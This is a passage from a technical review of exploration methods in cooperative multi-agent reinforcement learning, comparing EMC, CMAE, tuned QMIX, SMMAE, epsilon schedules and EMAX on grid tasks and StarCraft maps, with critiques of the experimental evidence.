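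A curiosity bonus can mislead agents if part of the environment never becomes predictable. To test this, Zheng and colleagues added a region to the grid that gives random rewards with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of up to 0.25. They compared EMC with two simpler bonuses, both built on VDN.

EMC-TD uses VDN's learning error, the gap between Q_tot and its one-step target, as its curiosity signal. That target includes the latest reward, so the error never disappears in the noisy region. EMC-Ind leaves out the reward and measures how far each individual Q-value is from its slowly updated copy. This gap depends on how fast the copy is updated, not on how often the agents have visited a situation.

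EMC did best, followed by EMC-Ind and then EMC-TD. With the strongest noise, EMC still reached the goal, while EMC-Ind and EMC-TD kept the agents in the noisy region and never found it. EMC's predictors learn a smoothed value in which random rewards largely average out, so their error shrinks with training. Plain VDN also failed, but it spent less time in the noisy region than EMC-TD, so with enough noise a poorly chosen bonus can be worse than having no bonus.

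Another variant replaced each agent's chosen action with a random one at a fixed error rate. Zheng and colleagues set the penalty to 2 and compared EMC with MAVEN, VDN, QMIX and both versions of Weighted QMIX. At error rates of up to 20%, EMC solved the game and clearly beat the others. At 30% and 50%, all the methods, including EMC, struggled.

At those rates, the errors damage learning, but the game is still worth playing. With 50% errors, an agent carries out its intended step 60% of the time, because a random replacement is sometimes the intended action. Two agents that try the final step together earn 0.36 × 10 − 0.48 × 2 ≈ 2.6 on average.

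The appendix presents this experiment as a study of the episodic memory, but it does not test EMC without the memory, so it cannot show whether the memory caused the failures. The results at 20% and above are means over the runs, while those at 10% and below are medians. A few successful runs can raise a mean without changing a median, so the boundary between success and failure is less precise than it looks.

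### Predator-prey and 17 StarCraft maps

Zheng and colleagues also ran the predator-prey game from the Weighted QMIX experiments. EMC did well with each of the three factorisations. Weighted QMIX was the only baseline that learned the game, while QMIX, QPLEX, MAVEN, QPLEX-Global and QPLEX-Local all failed.

Zheng and colleagues combined EMC with QPLEX and ran it on the 14 SMAC maps and three larger StarCraft maps for at most 2 million steps. They counted a method as best on a map if its median win rate was at least 1/32 (one test battle) higher than any other method's. By this measure, EMC was best on up to six maps, depending on the stage of training. It was behind on three and tied for best on the rest.

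EMC's clearest wins were on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. On 6h_vs_8z, it was level with RODE, a method that gives agents learned roles and restricts each role to some of the actions. EMC also learned fastest and scored highest on the three added maps. On several easy maps, its advantage was speed. In bane_vs_bane, a battle between two identical armies of 24 units, EMC won every test battle after fewer than 200,000 steps, while QPLEX levelled off just below 100% after about 300,000.

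On five other maps, including MMM2 and the battle of 27 Marines against 30, EMC performed about as well as the best baselines. MAVEN had the lowest scores on all five, even though it was built for exploration.

MAVEN is at a greater disadvantage in this comparison than it may seem. Mahajan and colleagues had trained it five times as long, and here each of its 16 latent values was used in only about 1,250 battles, assuming a battle lasts 100 steps. MAVEN also builds on QMIX, while EMC builds on QPLEX. The scores show that MAVEN learns slowly on these maps, but they are weak evidence of how well it would explore with more training.

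The QMIX baseline had its default settings, and a tuned QMIX later won on corridor and 6h_vs_8z with no bonus at all.

### What curiosity added on StarCraft

Removing one part of EMC at a time should show which part produced these results. On corridor, EMC without curiosity could not solve the map, and EMC without the memory learned more slowly than the full method. On 2s3z and 3s5z, EMC did equally well with and without curiosity, and the memory again sped up learning. The curiosity weight on those two maps was already only 0.0001, so removing curiosity changed the method very little, and equal performance was almost certain in advance. The result is therefore weak evidence for Zheng and colleagues' inference that epsilon-greedy explores well enough on easy maps, though the inference may be true.

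Corridor is therefore the only map where the EMC paper removed curiosity from a version with a substantial bonus. Na and colleagues later tried EMC's curiosity bonus together with an episodic memory on Super Hard maps. The bonus lowered performance on all of them except corridor, and they left it out of their own method on those maps. The bonus was also large on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z, where EMC beat plain QPLEX, but EMC differs from QPLEX in both memory and curiosity, so those results don't isolate the effect of curiosity.

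Zheng and colleagues also compared EMC with versions that took the bonus from other sources, using the three Super Hard maps and the larger weight, and EMC did better than all of them. One version trained each agent's Q-values separately instead of with a VDN. This fairly tests whether training the team's values together makes the bonus more useful, since the prediction method stayed the same. Another version was meant to represent global curiosity, but it took its bonus from the learning error of a central network that uses all the agents' histories and actions. It therefore differed from EMC in both its input and how it computed the bonus, and the noisy-reward experiments had already shown learning errors to be a poor source of curiosity. The grid game is better evidence on global versus local novelty, because QPLEX-Global and QPLEX-Local differ only in their input.

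### What the bonus can signal before the first reward

EMC's argument for predicting Q-values applies only once the agents have seen some reward. Until then, every reward in the learning target is zero, so the VDN's values drift from the arbitrary output of random weights towards zero wherever the agents go. The predictors start from different random weights and gradually learn to match these values. Their error is large in unfamiliar histories and small in familiar ones, but it carries no information about teammates, because teammates affect an agent's Q-value only through the target. At this stage, EMC's bonus is much the same as QPLEX-Local's.

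The memory doesn't help either, because every stored return is zero. Na and colleagues similarly note that their own method may not have a strong effect until the team has reached some successful states, and they suggest that a curiosity bonus could help until then.

The two bonuses differ once the team finds a reward. Q-learning passes the reward back along the path that led to it, changing the Q-values at each step it reaches. The predictors lag behind these changes, so EMC gives the agents a bonus for returning to the region where the team is still learning the value of its actions. QPLEX-Local gives them no bonus once that region is familiar to them.

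In the grid game, the penalty provides this early signal. A randomly moving agent is much more likely to reach its goal alone than together with its teammate, and the team loses 2 points for each lone arrival. The Q-values near the goals therefore begin to change long before the team first earns the reward of 10, and the bonus can lead the agents there. Without a penalty, the agents would get no feedback from the goals until they first arrived together, but that setting was easy enough for VDN and QMIX to solve without curiosity. None of the five settings combines a hard search with no early feedback.

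The StarCraft experiments do not test EMC with sparse rewards, because Zheng and colleagues used the default reward, which rewards every point of damage. Na and colleagues included EMC as a baseline in simulated football, where the team receives +1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one and no other reward. Their method, EMU, outperformed the baselines, including EMC.

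## CMAE: sending all agents towards one rarely visited state

In *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021) describe cooperative multi-agent exploration (CMAE), which chooses one state that the team has rarely visited and trains all the agents to reach it together. MAVEN instead commits the team to one of 16 learned behaviours, and EMC commits it indirectly through a bonus.

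The running example is Push-Box, a game in which two agents move on a 15-by-15 grid that also contains a heavy box. The box moves only if both agents push it in the same direction at the same step, and the team gets a reward only when the box reaches the wall. On an L-by-L grid, n agents and a box have L²⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ joint positions. For L = 15, that is 11.4 million for two agents and 577 billion for four. The reward depends only on the box's position, and the box has L² = 225 positions however many agents there are. A team that tries to visit all joint positions equally often will spend nearly all its time moving around a stationary box.

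### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

In CMAE, Liu and colleagues train two policies per agent, and both learn from the same replay buffer. The target policy learns only from the task's reward, while the exploration policy also gets a bonus for every stored step whose state is the current goal. All the agents share that goal, and the algorithm chooses a new one every few episodes. During training, the agents act according to a mixture of the two policies, and the exploration policy's share falls linearly to zero.

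Unlike EMC's curiosity bonus, the goal bonus never enters the values that the team finally acts on, so a badly chosen goal wastes data but doesn't train the target policy to value that goal. However, the target policy has to learn from data collected mostly by another policy, so the method needs an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning.

CMAE always picks the goal from the replay buffer, so the team has already been there at least once. The stored path to the goal starts earning the bonus as soon as CMAE picks the goal, so the exploration policies can learn the way back without rediscovering it. The agents then find new states by acting from the goal once they have returned to it. In Push-Box, a good goal is a state with the box one square from its start, because one more joint push from there moves it somewhere new.

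### How CMAE chooses the goal

The state is a list of numbers. Push-Box has six, the row and column of each agent and of the box. A projection, which Liu and colleagues call a restricted space, keeps some of these numbers and ignores the rest. CMAE counts how often each value of a projection has occurred and chooses a goal in two steps.

It first picks a projection that the team has explored unevenly, using the normalised entropy

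η = − Σ p(v) log p(v) / log N

where p(v) is the share of visits with value v and N is the number of distinct values seen so far. If all values are equally common, η is 1. If nearly all visits have the same value, η is close to 0. The probability of picking a projection is proportional to e^(−η), so uneven projections come up more often.

CMAE then draws a random batch of states from the replay buffer and takes the one whose projected value has the lowest count. That whole state, including the agents' positions, becomes the goal.

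Suppose the box has spent 90% of the time in its starting column and 5% in each neighbouring column. The normalised entropy of the box's column is then 0.36. If the box's row has the same distribution and the agents have spread evenly over the grid, CMAE picks one of the two box coordinates 49% of the time, compared with 33% if it chose uniformly at random among the six coordinates. If it picks the box's column, the goal will be a state in which the box has moved sideways, provided the batch contains one.

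This preference is weak, because η lies between 0 and 1 and so no projection can be more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as another. Liu and colleagues also set the normalised entropy to infinity for any variable that has only ever had one value, so CMAE never picks it. That makes sense for true constants, but it also rules out the box's coordinates until the agents first move the box. The first joint push therefore has to happen by chance, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that concern the agents' own positions.

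CMAE starts with projections onto single variables. At regular intervals, it adds every projection that contains all the variables of the projection it has just picked, plus one more variable. If it has just picked the box's column, it adds the box's full position and the four combinations of the box's column with an agent's row or column. Liu and colleagues call the growing collection a space tree. A state with M variables has 2ᴹ projections, so the tree can cover only a small part of them in larger tasks. Liu and colleagues stopped at projections onto three variables in all their experiments. Where variables are continuous, as in StarCraft, a hash function groups similar values and CMAE counts visits to each group.

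### How much a shared goal saves

Liu and colleagues analyse the shared goal in a one-step game with m joint actions, where the team wants to try every joint action at least once. With a shared goal, the agents always choose a joint action they have not tried, so they need m steps.

Without one, they pick joint actions uniformly at random. After they have seen i − 1 different joint actions, the next one is new with probability (m − i + 1)/m, so finding it takes m/(m − i + 1) steps on average. Adding this up for all m joint actions gives

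m (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m) ≈ m (ln m + 0.58)

This is the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many random packets it takes to complete a set of coupons. Two agents with ten actions each have m = 100 joint actions, and the team needs 100 steps to try them all with a shared goal and about 519 without one. The team spends more than half of the 519 steps finding the last ten joint actions.

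The saving in steps grows only logarithmically with the number of joint actions, m. It is a factor of 5 for 100 joint actions, 14 for a million, and 97 for the 10⁴² joint actions in the battle of 27 Marines, where even m steps are far too many to take. If only one of 100 joint actions gives a reward, a team that acts at random needs 100 steps on average to find it, and a team that tries each joint action once in random order needs about 50.

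Uniformly random play is a generous baseline, though, because epsilon-greedy agents with a small ε explore more slowly. With ε = 0.05 and ten actions each, two agents take a particular joint action in which both deviate from their greedy choices once in 40,000 steps on average, and they need about 200,000 steps to try all 81 such joint actions. The analysis also leaves out the training needed to learn how to reach a goal many steps away, which a one-step game doesn't require.

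The projections could help much more. In Push-Box, counting only the box's position reduces 11.4 million states to 225, a factor of about 50,000. Liu and colleagues also analyze a one-step game in which the payoff depends on only one agent's action. They prove that with l actions per agent, trying each agent's actions separately finds the best payoff in at most 2l steps, while going through the joint actions can take l² − l + 1. For ten actions, that is 20 steps compared with 91.

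But 91 is the worst case. Random joint actions would find the best payoff in 10 steps on average, because they vary the relevant agent's action along with the irrelevant one. The proof therefore doesn't capture the main reason for using projections, which is that some variables are much harder to change than others. The agents' positions change at almost every step, while the box moves only after a joint push. In 3 million steps, a Push-Box team can visit less than a third of the 11.4 million states, so most full states have a count of 0 or 1. These counts make a state with the box in a new place look no rarer than one with an agent in a new corner, but counting only the box's position shows the difference.

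### Grid tasks and the influence-based methods

Liu and colleagues tested CMAE on tasks from *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Besides Push-Box, these include Pass, where a door between two rooms stays open only while an agent stands on a switch. Each room has one switch, and both agents start in the same room. One agent has to hold the door open while the other crosses, and the other then has to hold it open from the second switch. The team gets a reward only when both have crossed. Secret-Room has three small rooms behind doors, and only one of the rooms earns the reward. In Island, two agents have to kill an animal that is too strong for either alone.

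Wang and colleagues designed two intrinsic rewards for these tasks, both based on one agent's influence on another. EITI (exploration via information-theoretic influence) rewards agent 1 when its state and action make agent 2's next state more likely:

log [ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ]

If agent 2 gets through the door in 1% of its attempts overall, but always succeeds when agent 1 is on the switch, then each time agent 2 goes through with agent 1 on the switch, agent 1 earns a reward of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 before weighting. EDTI (exploration via decision-theoretic influence) also accounts for the reward agent 2 can expect afterwards. In Secret-Room, EITI kept rewarding all three doors equally, while EDTI came to favour the door that mattered.

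Both methods have to estimate how each agent's next state depends on the states and actions of the whole team, and the number of these combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even with two agents, Wang and colleagues' table of frequencies had 100 million entries and took up 1.6 GB per agent. A small neural network reduced that to under 1 MB but made learning slightly slower. For larger teams, Wang and colleagues add up each agent's influence on each teammate, which makes 90 terms for ten agents, but their largest test had only four agents.

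CMAE, built on ordinary Q-learning, solved Pass, Secret-Room and Push-Box in every run within 3 million steps. On Island, it reached a success rate of 55%. Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration, Q-learning with a count-based bonus, EITI and EDTI all ended the same comparison with a success rate of 0 on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues then trained EITI and EDTI for up to 500 million steps to see how many they would need. The table gives the number of steps, in millions, each method needed to reach a given success rate.

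| Task | Success rate | CMAE | EITI | EDTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 80% | 2.4 | 384 | 381 |
| Secret-Room | 80% | 2.4 | 448 | 382 |
| Push-Box | 80% | 2.3 | 307 | 160 |
| Island | 20% | 7.5 | 480 | 322 |
| Island | 50% | 13.9 | over 500 | over 500 |

Better exploration can't explain the whole gap. EITI and EDTI use PPO, which here collected 16,384 steps before each update, while CMAE's Q-learning reuses old data from its buffer. Liu and colleagues mainly attribute the slow progress of EITI and EDTI to this difference. They tried updating more often, but that lowered the success rate on Secret-Room from 80% to 55–60%, or to 0% with the shortest update interval.

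The Q-learning baselines are more informative because they share CMAE's learning algorithm. Adding a count-based bonus was not enough. Like CMAE, the bonus rewards new states, but it has no projections or shared goal. In Secret-Room, agents with epsilon-greedy exploration were still mostly in the starting room after 1.5 million steps, while CMAE's agents often entered all three small rooms.

CMAE's advantage was less consistent with denser rewards. Liu and colleagues added small rewards for getting closer to the switches, the doors or the wall. CMAE still clearly beat plain Q-learning on Pass and Secret-Room, but on Push-Box it earned an average of 1.38, compared with 1.58 for Q-learning.

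Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) retested CMAE in *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* and measured how many steps it took to first reach the goal. It needed about 1 million steps on Push-Box, 1.4 million on Secret-Room and 2.1 million on Pass. On Push-Box, the standard deviation over five runs was nearly as large as the mean, which is consistent with CMAE depending on chance for the first push. CMAE did not find the reward within 3 million steps in Large-Pass, a version of Pass with more space to explore.

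Qu and colleagues' own method, LEMAE, targets states that matter for the task instead of rarely visited ones. A language model reads a description of the task and writes short programs that recognise such states, for example one in which an agent has opened the door. LEMAE then rewards the team for progress towards them. It found the reward 5 to 14 times faster than CMAE on the three smaller tasks, and it also solved Large-Pass. Rarely visited states are often unimportant for the task, and maps of the agents' movements in Pass suggest that this slowed CMAE, whose agents spent much of their time covering the first room.

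### Three StarCraft maps

For StarCraft, Liu and colleagues combined CMAE with QMIX and gave the team a reward of 1 for eliminating all the enemies and 0 otherwise. The table shows success rates averaged over five runs. The bonus is again count-based.

| Map | CMAE | QMIX | QMIX + bonus | Weighted QMIX | Weighted QMIX + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m (3 Marines against 3) | 47.7% | 0% | 11.7% | 2.7% | 11.5% |
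| 2m_vs_1z (2 Marines against 1 Zealot) | 44.3% | 0% | 19.8% | 0% | 19.4% |
| 3s_vs_5z (3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CMAE did best on the first two maps, but these are very easy battles. With the dense reward, every method in the table won at least 95% of them. CMAE's standard deviation on 3m was 35 percentage points, so its success varied greatly from run to run.

Liu and colleagues also tested CMAE on 3m with parts removed. Without separate exploration and target policies, the success rate fell from 47.7% to 25.4%. With counts over full states instead of projections, it fell to 9.4%, about the same as QMIX with a count-based bonus. This supports the view that CMAE's success comes mostly from the projections, although results varied enough between runs to make the exact figures unreliable. No experiment gave each agent its own goal, so the value of a shared goal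 is untested.

On 3s_vs_5z, the Stalkers have to scatter the Zealots and kill them one at a time. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of discovering this strategy without intermediate rewards. The limit of three variables may also have contributed. Victory on 3s_vs_5z depends on ten variables (the health and shields of five Zealots), compared with three on 3m (the health of three Marines) and two on 2m_vs_1z (the health and shield of one Zealot). LEMAE later won 83% of its battles on 3s_vs_5z, also with a reward only for winning.

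### Which variables to explore

CMAE assumes that the reward depends on a few state variables and that each of them is a separate entry in the state. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* mentions concerns about scalability and says that building the space tree takes domain knowledge. Liu and colleagues stress that their rule for picking projections uses no domain knowledge. But a state that lists the box's row and column already contains much of that knowledge. If the state were an image, no single pixel would correspond to the box's position, so counting individual pixel values would help little.

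The number of projections is a problem even when the variables are easy to read from the state. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) lists 68 state variables for the 3s_vs_5z map and 282 for the corridor map, which give about 50,000 and 3.7 million possible combinations of three variables, respectively.

FIM ranks single variables rather than combinations of them. Like CMAE, it favours those with low entropy, but much more strongly, since the least varied variable can get up to 22,000 times the weight of the most varied one. FIM then rewards the agents for changing these variables together. The reward for changing a variable grows if the team has been changing it over the preceding steps, which encourages the agents to keep changing it.

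Park and colleagues tested this on Push-2-Box, a two-box variant in which the agents must keep pushing the same box to get it to the wall in time. FIM solved it, while QMIX and three other exploration methods failed. FIM also failed when either the entropy weights or the reward for persistence was removed. So knowing that the boxes matter is not enough if the agents keep switching between them. CMAE should prevent this by holding one shared goal for several episodes, but Park and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

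## Tuned QMIX: how far epsilon-greedy itself can be pushed

MAVEN and EMC originally beat QMIX with its default settings. In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Jian Hu and colleagues kept QMIX's mixing network and per-agent epsilon-greedy exploration but tuned the annealing period and the other settings. They trained for 10 million steps and reported the best median test win rate over five runs. The "common settings" columns show results from using one group of settings on nearly all the maps.

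| Map | QMIX before tuning | QMIX tuned for the map | QMIX, common settings | VDN, common settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 93% | 84% | 87% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 93% | 75% | 43% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MMM2 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

### What they changed

The largest single gain came from changing the optimiser, the rule that uses the gradient of the training loss to update the network's weights. QMIX normally uses RMSProp, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradient. Adam does this too, but it also averages recent gradients, so updates build up when successive gradients point the same way. With eight copies of the game running in parallel, replacing RMSProp with Adam raised the win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points. Corridor was one of the maps where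 MAVEN and EMC had looked strongest, and a change unrelated to exploration was enough to solve it.

The second change was to the learning target. Ordinary Q-learning uses one real reward and then an estimate of the remaining return. Peng's Q(λ), a form of eligibility trace, averages targets that use one, two, three or more real rewards before the estimate, and gives longer ones less weight. The extra real rewards help early in training, when the estimates are poor. Apart from discounting, a reward k steps ahead enters the target with weight λᵏ. At λ = 0.6, the common setting, a reward five steps ahead has a weight of 8% and one ten steps ahead has 0.6%. At λ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead has a weight of 35%, but the targets varied so much that performance fell. The best value on 6h_vs_8z was 0.3.

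Widening the network from 64 to 256 units added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Most of the benefit came from the recurrent layer, which carries each agent's memory of the battle. A replay buffer of 5,000 episodes worked better than one of 20,000. Old episodes soon show teammates acting in ways they no longer do, so the usual single-agent advice to store a lot works less well for teams. A 2023 blog version of the paper adds that shrinking the buffer below 5,000 also hurt performance.

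Running fewer games in parallel gave better results for the same number of steps, because the networks received more updates. Jian Hu and colleagues still ran eight at once, which let them collect 10 million steps in nine hours on one desktop processor and one graphics card.

### Annealing over 500,000 steps

Only one of the changes concerned exploration. Lengthening the epsilon annealing period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but learning collapsed at 1,000,000 steps. In the MAVEN experiments, QMIX annealed epsilon over 50,000 steps, a tenth of the length that worked best here.

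The longer annealing schedule may help on 6h_vs_8z because it gives the team more steps on which all six agents draw a random action. The probability of this on any one step is ε⁶. If ε falls linearly from 1 to 0.05, it happens on about 15% of the steps in the annealing period.

| Annealing period | Steps on which all six agents explore at once |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 7,500 |
| 100,000 | 15,000 |
| 500,000 | 75,000 |

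After annealing, when ε = 0.05, the team can expect 0.15 such steps in the rest of a 10-million-step run. Lengthening the annealing period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raises the total number of random actions per agent by only about a third, because random actions at ε = 0.05 also add up over millions of steps. The longer schedule therefore mostly adds steps on which many agents deviate together, but they still deviate independently rather than following a shared plan.

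The blog version attributes the collapse at 1,000,000 steps to too much exploration noise. But annealing over a million steps is not always too long, since it let QMIX win battles on corridor in the Weighted QMIX experiments. The new learning target, Peng's Q(λ), may be the cause. It includes the real rewards that followed random actions, without correcting for the randomness, so its values become less accurate the longer ε stays high. Jian Hu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and recommend tuning the annealing period for each task.

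For sparse rewards, the evidence on annealing is thinner. In a student course project, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation* (2025), Allman, Thang and colleagues trained QMIX in a simulated warehouse where robots earn rewards only for deliveries. With the default settings, including annealing over 50,000 steps, the robots learned nothing in 2 million steps. With annealing over 5 million steps, two robots reached an average return of 3.25, compared with 0.05 for random play. The students call the longer schedule essential, but they also made the batches 8 times larger, the buffer 40 times larger and the training 10 times longer, and any of these changes could have contributed.

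### How far to trust the tuned scores

The per-map scores overstate QMIX's performance. The settings in Jian Hu and colleagues' search form 576 combinations, and picking the best one separately for each map makes it more likely that a high score is partly luck. The blog version also drops the highest and lowest scores before plotting to keep occasional crashes from affecting the results, which hides some of the instability that the tuned settings may have.

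The common settings are a fairer test because Jian Hu and colleagues chose them using only two maps, 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The 100% on corridor therefore comes from a map that was not used to choose the settings. The 84% on 6h_vs_8z is weaker evidence because that map kept its own annealing period of 500,000 steps, while the others used 100,000.

The retest covers VDN, QMIX, QPLEX, Weighted QMIX, another QMIX variant and several methods that learn policies directly, but not MAVEN or EMC. We therefore don't know how those two would do with Adam, Q(λ) and a tuned schedule, and either could still learn faster than QMIX. EMC's runs on these maps were at most a fifth as long as the tuned QMIX's. But the retest weakens the earlier comparisons as evidence that QMIX lost on these maps because it explored by epsilon-greedy.

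The tuned version has since become a standard baseline. *MA-JEPA* (2026), a paper on learned models of multi-agent environments, uses it in its benchmark with annealing over 100,000 steps. On a map like 6h_vs_8z, that setting would lose the 38 points gained from longer annealing.

### What SMAC's default maps measure

Jian Hu and colleagues attribute QMIX's success to the dense reward. They argue that damage can be credited to the agent that dealt it, each kill split among the agents nearby, and the victory bonus shared equally. If rewards divide up this way, a monotonic function, or even a plain sum, should represent the team's value well. VDN's scores fit this account. With the common settings, VDN won an average of about 90% of its battles across nine Hard and Super Hard maps, compared with 94% for QMIX.

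That argument is incomplete, though. Suppose two enemies each have one shot's worth of health left, and two Marines fire at the same time. If both pick the same target, one shot is wasted. Each Marine's best target depends on the other's choice, so the payoff is nonmonotonic even though every point of damage can be attributed to one Marine. Such cases may still occur on these maps, but VDN's high scores suggest that they do little to lower performance.

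A matrix game from the same paper shows how much the form of the reward can matter. The game is the earlier one with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, except that the agents earn 12 instead of 8 if both pick A. QMIX again learned to avoid A, but it learned to pick A when Jian Hu and colleagues changed the penalty for picking it alone to −0.5. If an agent judges actions by their average payoff, A is the better choice in the first version only when its teammate picks A more than a third of the time, and an epsilon-greedy teammate that prefers another action never does. In the second version, the teammate has to pick A only more than 1 time in 26, which it does whenever ε is above about 0.12.

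SMAC's default reward is closer to the second game. A failed joint attack carries no separate penalty, and the agents can improve step by step, first by hitting more often, then by concentrating fire, then by keeping units alive longer. Independent random actions are enough to find these improvements. Final win rates on the default maps therefore mostly measure how well and how stably a method learns from frequent rewards. Several methods reach 100% on some of these maps, where a better exploration method could only show its advantage by learning faster.

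### SMMAE: an epsilon that rises and falls

A schedule that lowers ε from 1 to 0.05 is defined by its final value as well as its length. *MESA* (2024) proves that the final value can matter a great deal in a simple one-step game for two agents. With a fixed ε of at most 1/2, the number of steps needed to learn the best joint action grows at least in proportion to the size of the action space divided by ε. If ε instead falls as 1/t, where t is the step number, the number of steps grows exponentially. An agent then makes only about ln T random choices by step T, so collecting N of them takes roughly eᴺ steps.

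In *Self-Motivated Multi-Agent Exploration*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) trained QMIX with Adam on StarCraft and varied only the final value of ε, at which annealing stops. A final value of 0.2 worked better than the usual 0.05 on 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and 0.1 worked better on corridor. With six agents, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the share of steps on which at least two agents explore from 3% to 34%, and reduces the share with no random draw from 74% to 26%. For VDN, the best values in their appendix were 0.05 on the first two maps and 0.2 or 0.3 on corridor.

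Since no single value suited every map, they designed a method, SMMAE, that adjusts the exploration rate during training. Each agent i has its own rate αᵢ. It starts at 1, falls to 0.05 over 50,000 steps, and then follows these rules:

1. A network tries to predict each agent's action from its teammates' observations. Its error is low if the agent's behaviour fits what the others see, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the team is coordinated.
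2. Every five episodes, the algorithm compares the error with a threshold. If the error is at or above it, αᵢ drops at once to 0.04, and the agent concentrates on learning to cooperate.
3. If the error is below the threshold, αᵢ rises by a tenth of the way from 0.04 to an upper limit of 0.3 or 0.4. Getting from the bottom to the top takes 50 episodes.
4. The upper limit itself falls steadily, so that by the end of training the agents hardly explore.

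The thresholds ranged from 0.6 to 1.5. At a threshold of 1.2, exploration increases once the network typically gives the action taken a probability above e^(−1.2), or 0.30. For comparison, guessing evenly among the 14 actions on 6h_vs_8z would give an error of 2.64. The rules probably also create a feedback loop, in which more exploration makes an agent's actions harder to predict, which raises the error and brings αᵢ down again. In the run that Zhang and colleagues plotted, the exploration rate did swing repeatedly between high and low values.

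SMMAE also replaces the random actions with a separate exploration policy, which each agent follows with probability αᵢ. This policy is trained on half the task's reward plus a bonus for unusual observations. The bonus is the reconstruction error of a network that each agent trains to compress and reconstruct its own observations. Each agent looks for observations that are new to it, and decides at every step whether to explore. Even at a rate of 0.4, it follows its exploration policy for five steps in a row only 1% of the time. SMMAE is therefore not committed exploration, because the agents share no plan and rarely explore for many steps in a row.

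Even so, SMMAE learned faster than Jian Hu and colleagues' tuned QMIX and ended with higher win rates on four Super Hard maps. The comparison has two weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues plotted 2 million steps of training for SMMAE on 6h_vs_8z. If they trained the tuned QMIX for the same number of steps, it had a fifth of the training for which its settings were chosen. They also used an older version of StarCraft II, and Jian Hu and colleagues warn that results from that version are not directly comparable with their own.

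In the ablations on 6h_vs_8z, a version of SMMAE with the adaptive rate but ordinary random actions ended with a win rate close to that of the full method, while a version with the learned exploration policy but a fixed final rate did only slightly better than QMIX. Nearly all the gain on this map therefore came from adapting ε. The learned policy sped up training on corridor and on 2c_vs_64zg, a map with two Colossi against 64 Zerglings. On corridor, SMMAE ended at almost the same win rate as EMC and used about 4 GB of graphics memory, compared with EMC's 15 GB.

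### An epsilon that depends on the number of joint actions

*Rethinking Exploration and Experience Exploitation in Value-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Borzilov, Skrynnik and Panov, 2025) makes a smaller change to QMIX, an epsilon-greedy rule that depends on the number of available joint actions divided by the number of agents. In StarCraft, this ratio changes during a battle because an agent can attack only enemies within range. On 6h_vs_8z, six Hydralisks far from the enemy have five actions each, so the team has 5⁶ = 15,625 joint actions, or about 2,600 per agent. With all eight Zealots in range, each Hydralisk has 13 actions, and the team has about 4.8 million joint actions, or 800,000 per agent. An annealing schedule based only on the step number uses the same epsilon in both situations, although a random joint action is about 300 times less likely to be the right one in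 the second.

Borzilov and colleagues also changed the replay buffer. QMIX normally replays whole episodes, whose steps closely resemble one another. They instead store rollouts, or stretches of play, to make the experience in a training batch less correlated. The new version did better than existing algorithms in four of seven scenarios from three environments and remained competitive in the other three scenarios. Because it included both changes, these results don't isolate the effect of the exploration rule. Borzilov and colleagues say, however, that a simple change to epsilon-greedy is enough to match the best existing methods.

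### EMAX: exploring where the estimates disagree

A further step is to keep the agents independent but stop choosing actions at random. In *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues introduce EMAX, which gives each agent five Q-functions instead of one. These start from different random weights and train on different samples of the team's experience. EMAX uses this ensemble in three ways.

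During training, an agent takes the action with the highest value of

mean + β × standard deviation

where both terms are over the five estimates and β sets how much disagreement counts. Suppose that an agent next to a heavy object has five estimates of 0.8 for moving away, and estimates of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3 for picking the object up. Moving has the higher mean, 0.8 against 0.6. But the estimates for picking up have a standard deviation of 1.2, so with β = 1 the agent scores picking up at 1.8 and tries it.

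The learning target uses the mean of the five estimates for the next step, which varies less than any single estimate. During testing, each agent takes the action that most of its Q-functions rank highest. In the example, four of the five favour moving, so the agent would move. The vote keeps one badly wrong estimate from spoiling a joint action.

In a single-agent task, disagreement among Q-functions mainly indicates a lack of data. Schäfer and colleagues argue that in a team it also marks the situations that call for coordination. If an object is too heavy for one agent, the reward for trying to lift it depends on whether a teammate tries on the same step. The rewards vary, so Q-functions trained on different samples estimate the value of lifting differently, whereas they agree on the value of moving if its reward doesn't depend on the teammate. Two agents beside the object can therefore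 both become optimistic about lifting it and try on the same step. Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.05 and six actions, two agents that both prefer another action would try to lift it together once in 14,400 steps on average.

Unlike Bootstrapped DQN, EMAX does not follow one Q-function for a whole episode, but its exploration can still last for many steps. A Q-value accounts for all future rewards, so disagreement between Q-functions about a distant joint action carries back to the steps that lead there.

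Schäfer and colleagues tested EMAX on 21 tasks with a shared reward, many of them sparse, from four environments. They added it to three existing algorithms:

| Base algorithm | Improvement with EMAX | Tasks with a higher final return |
|---|---|---|
| Independent DQN | 60% | 18 of 21 |
| VDN | 47% | 16 of 21 |
| QMIX | 538% | 20 of 21 |

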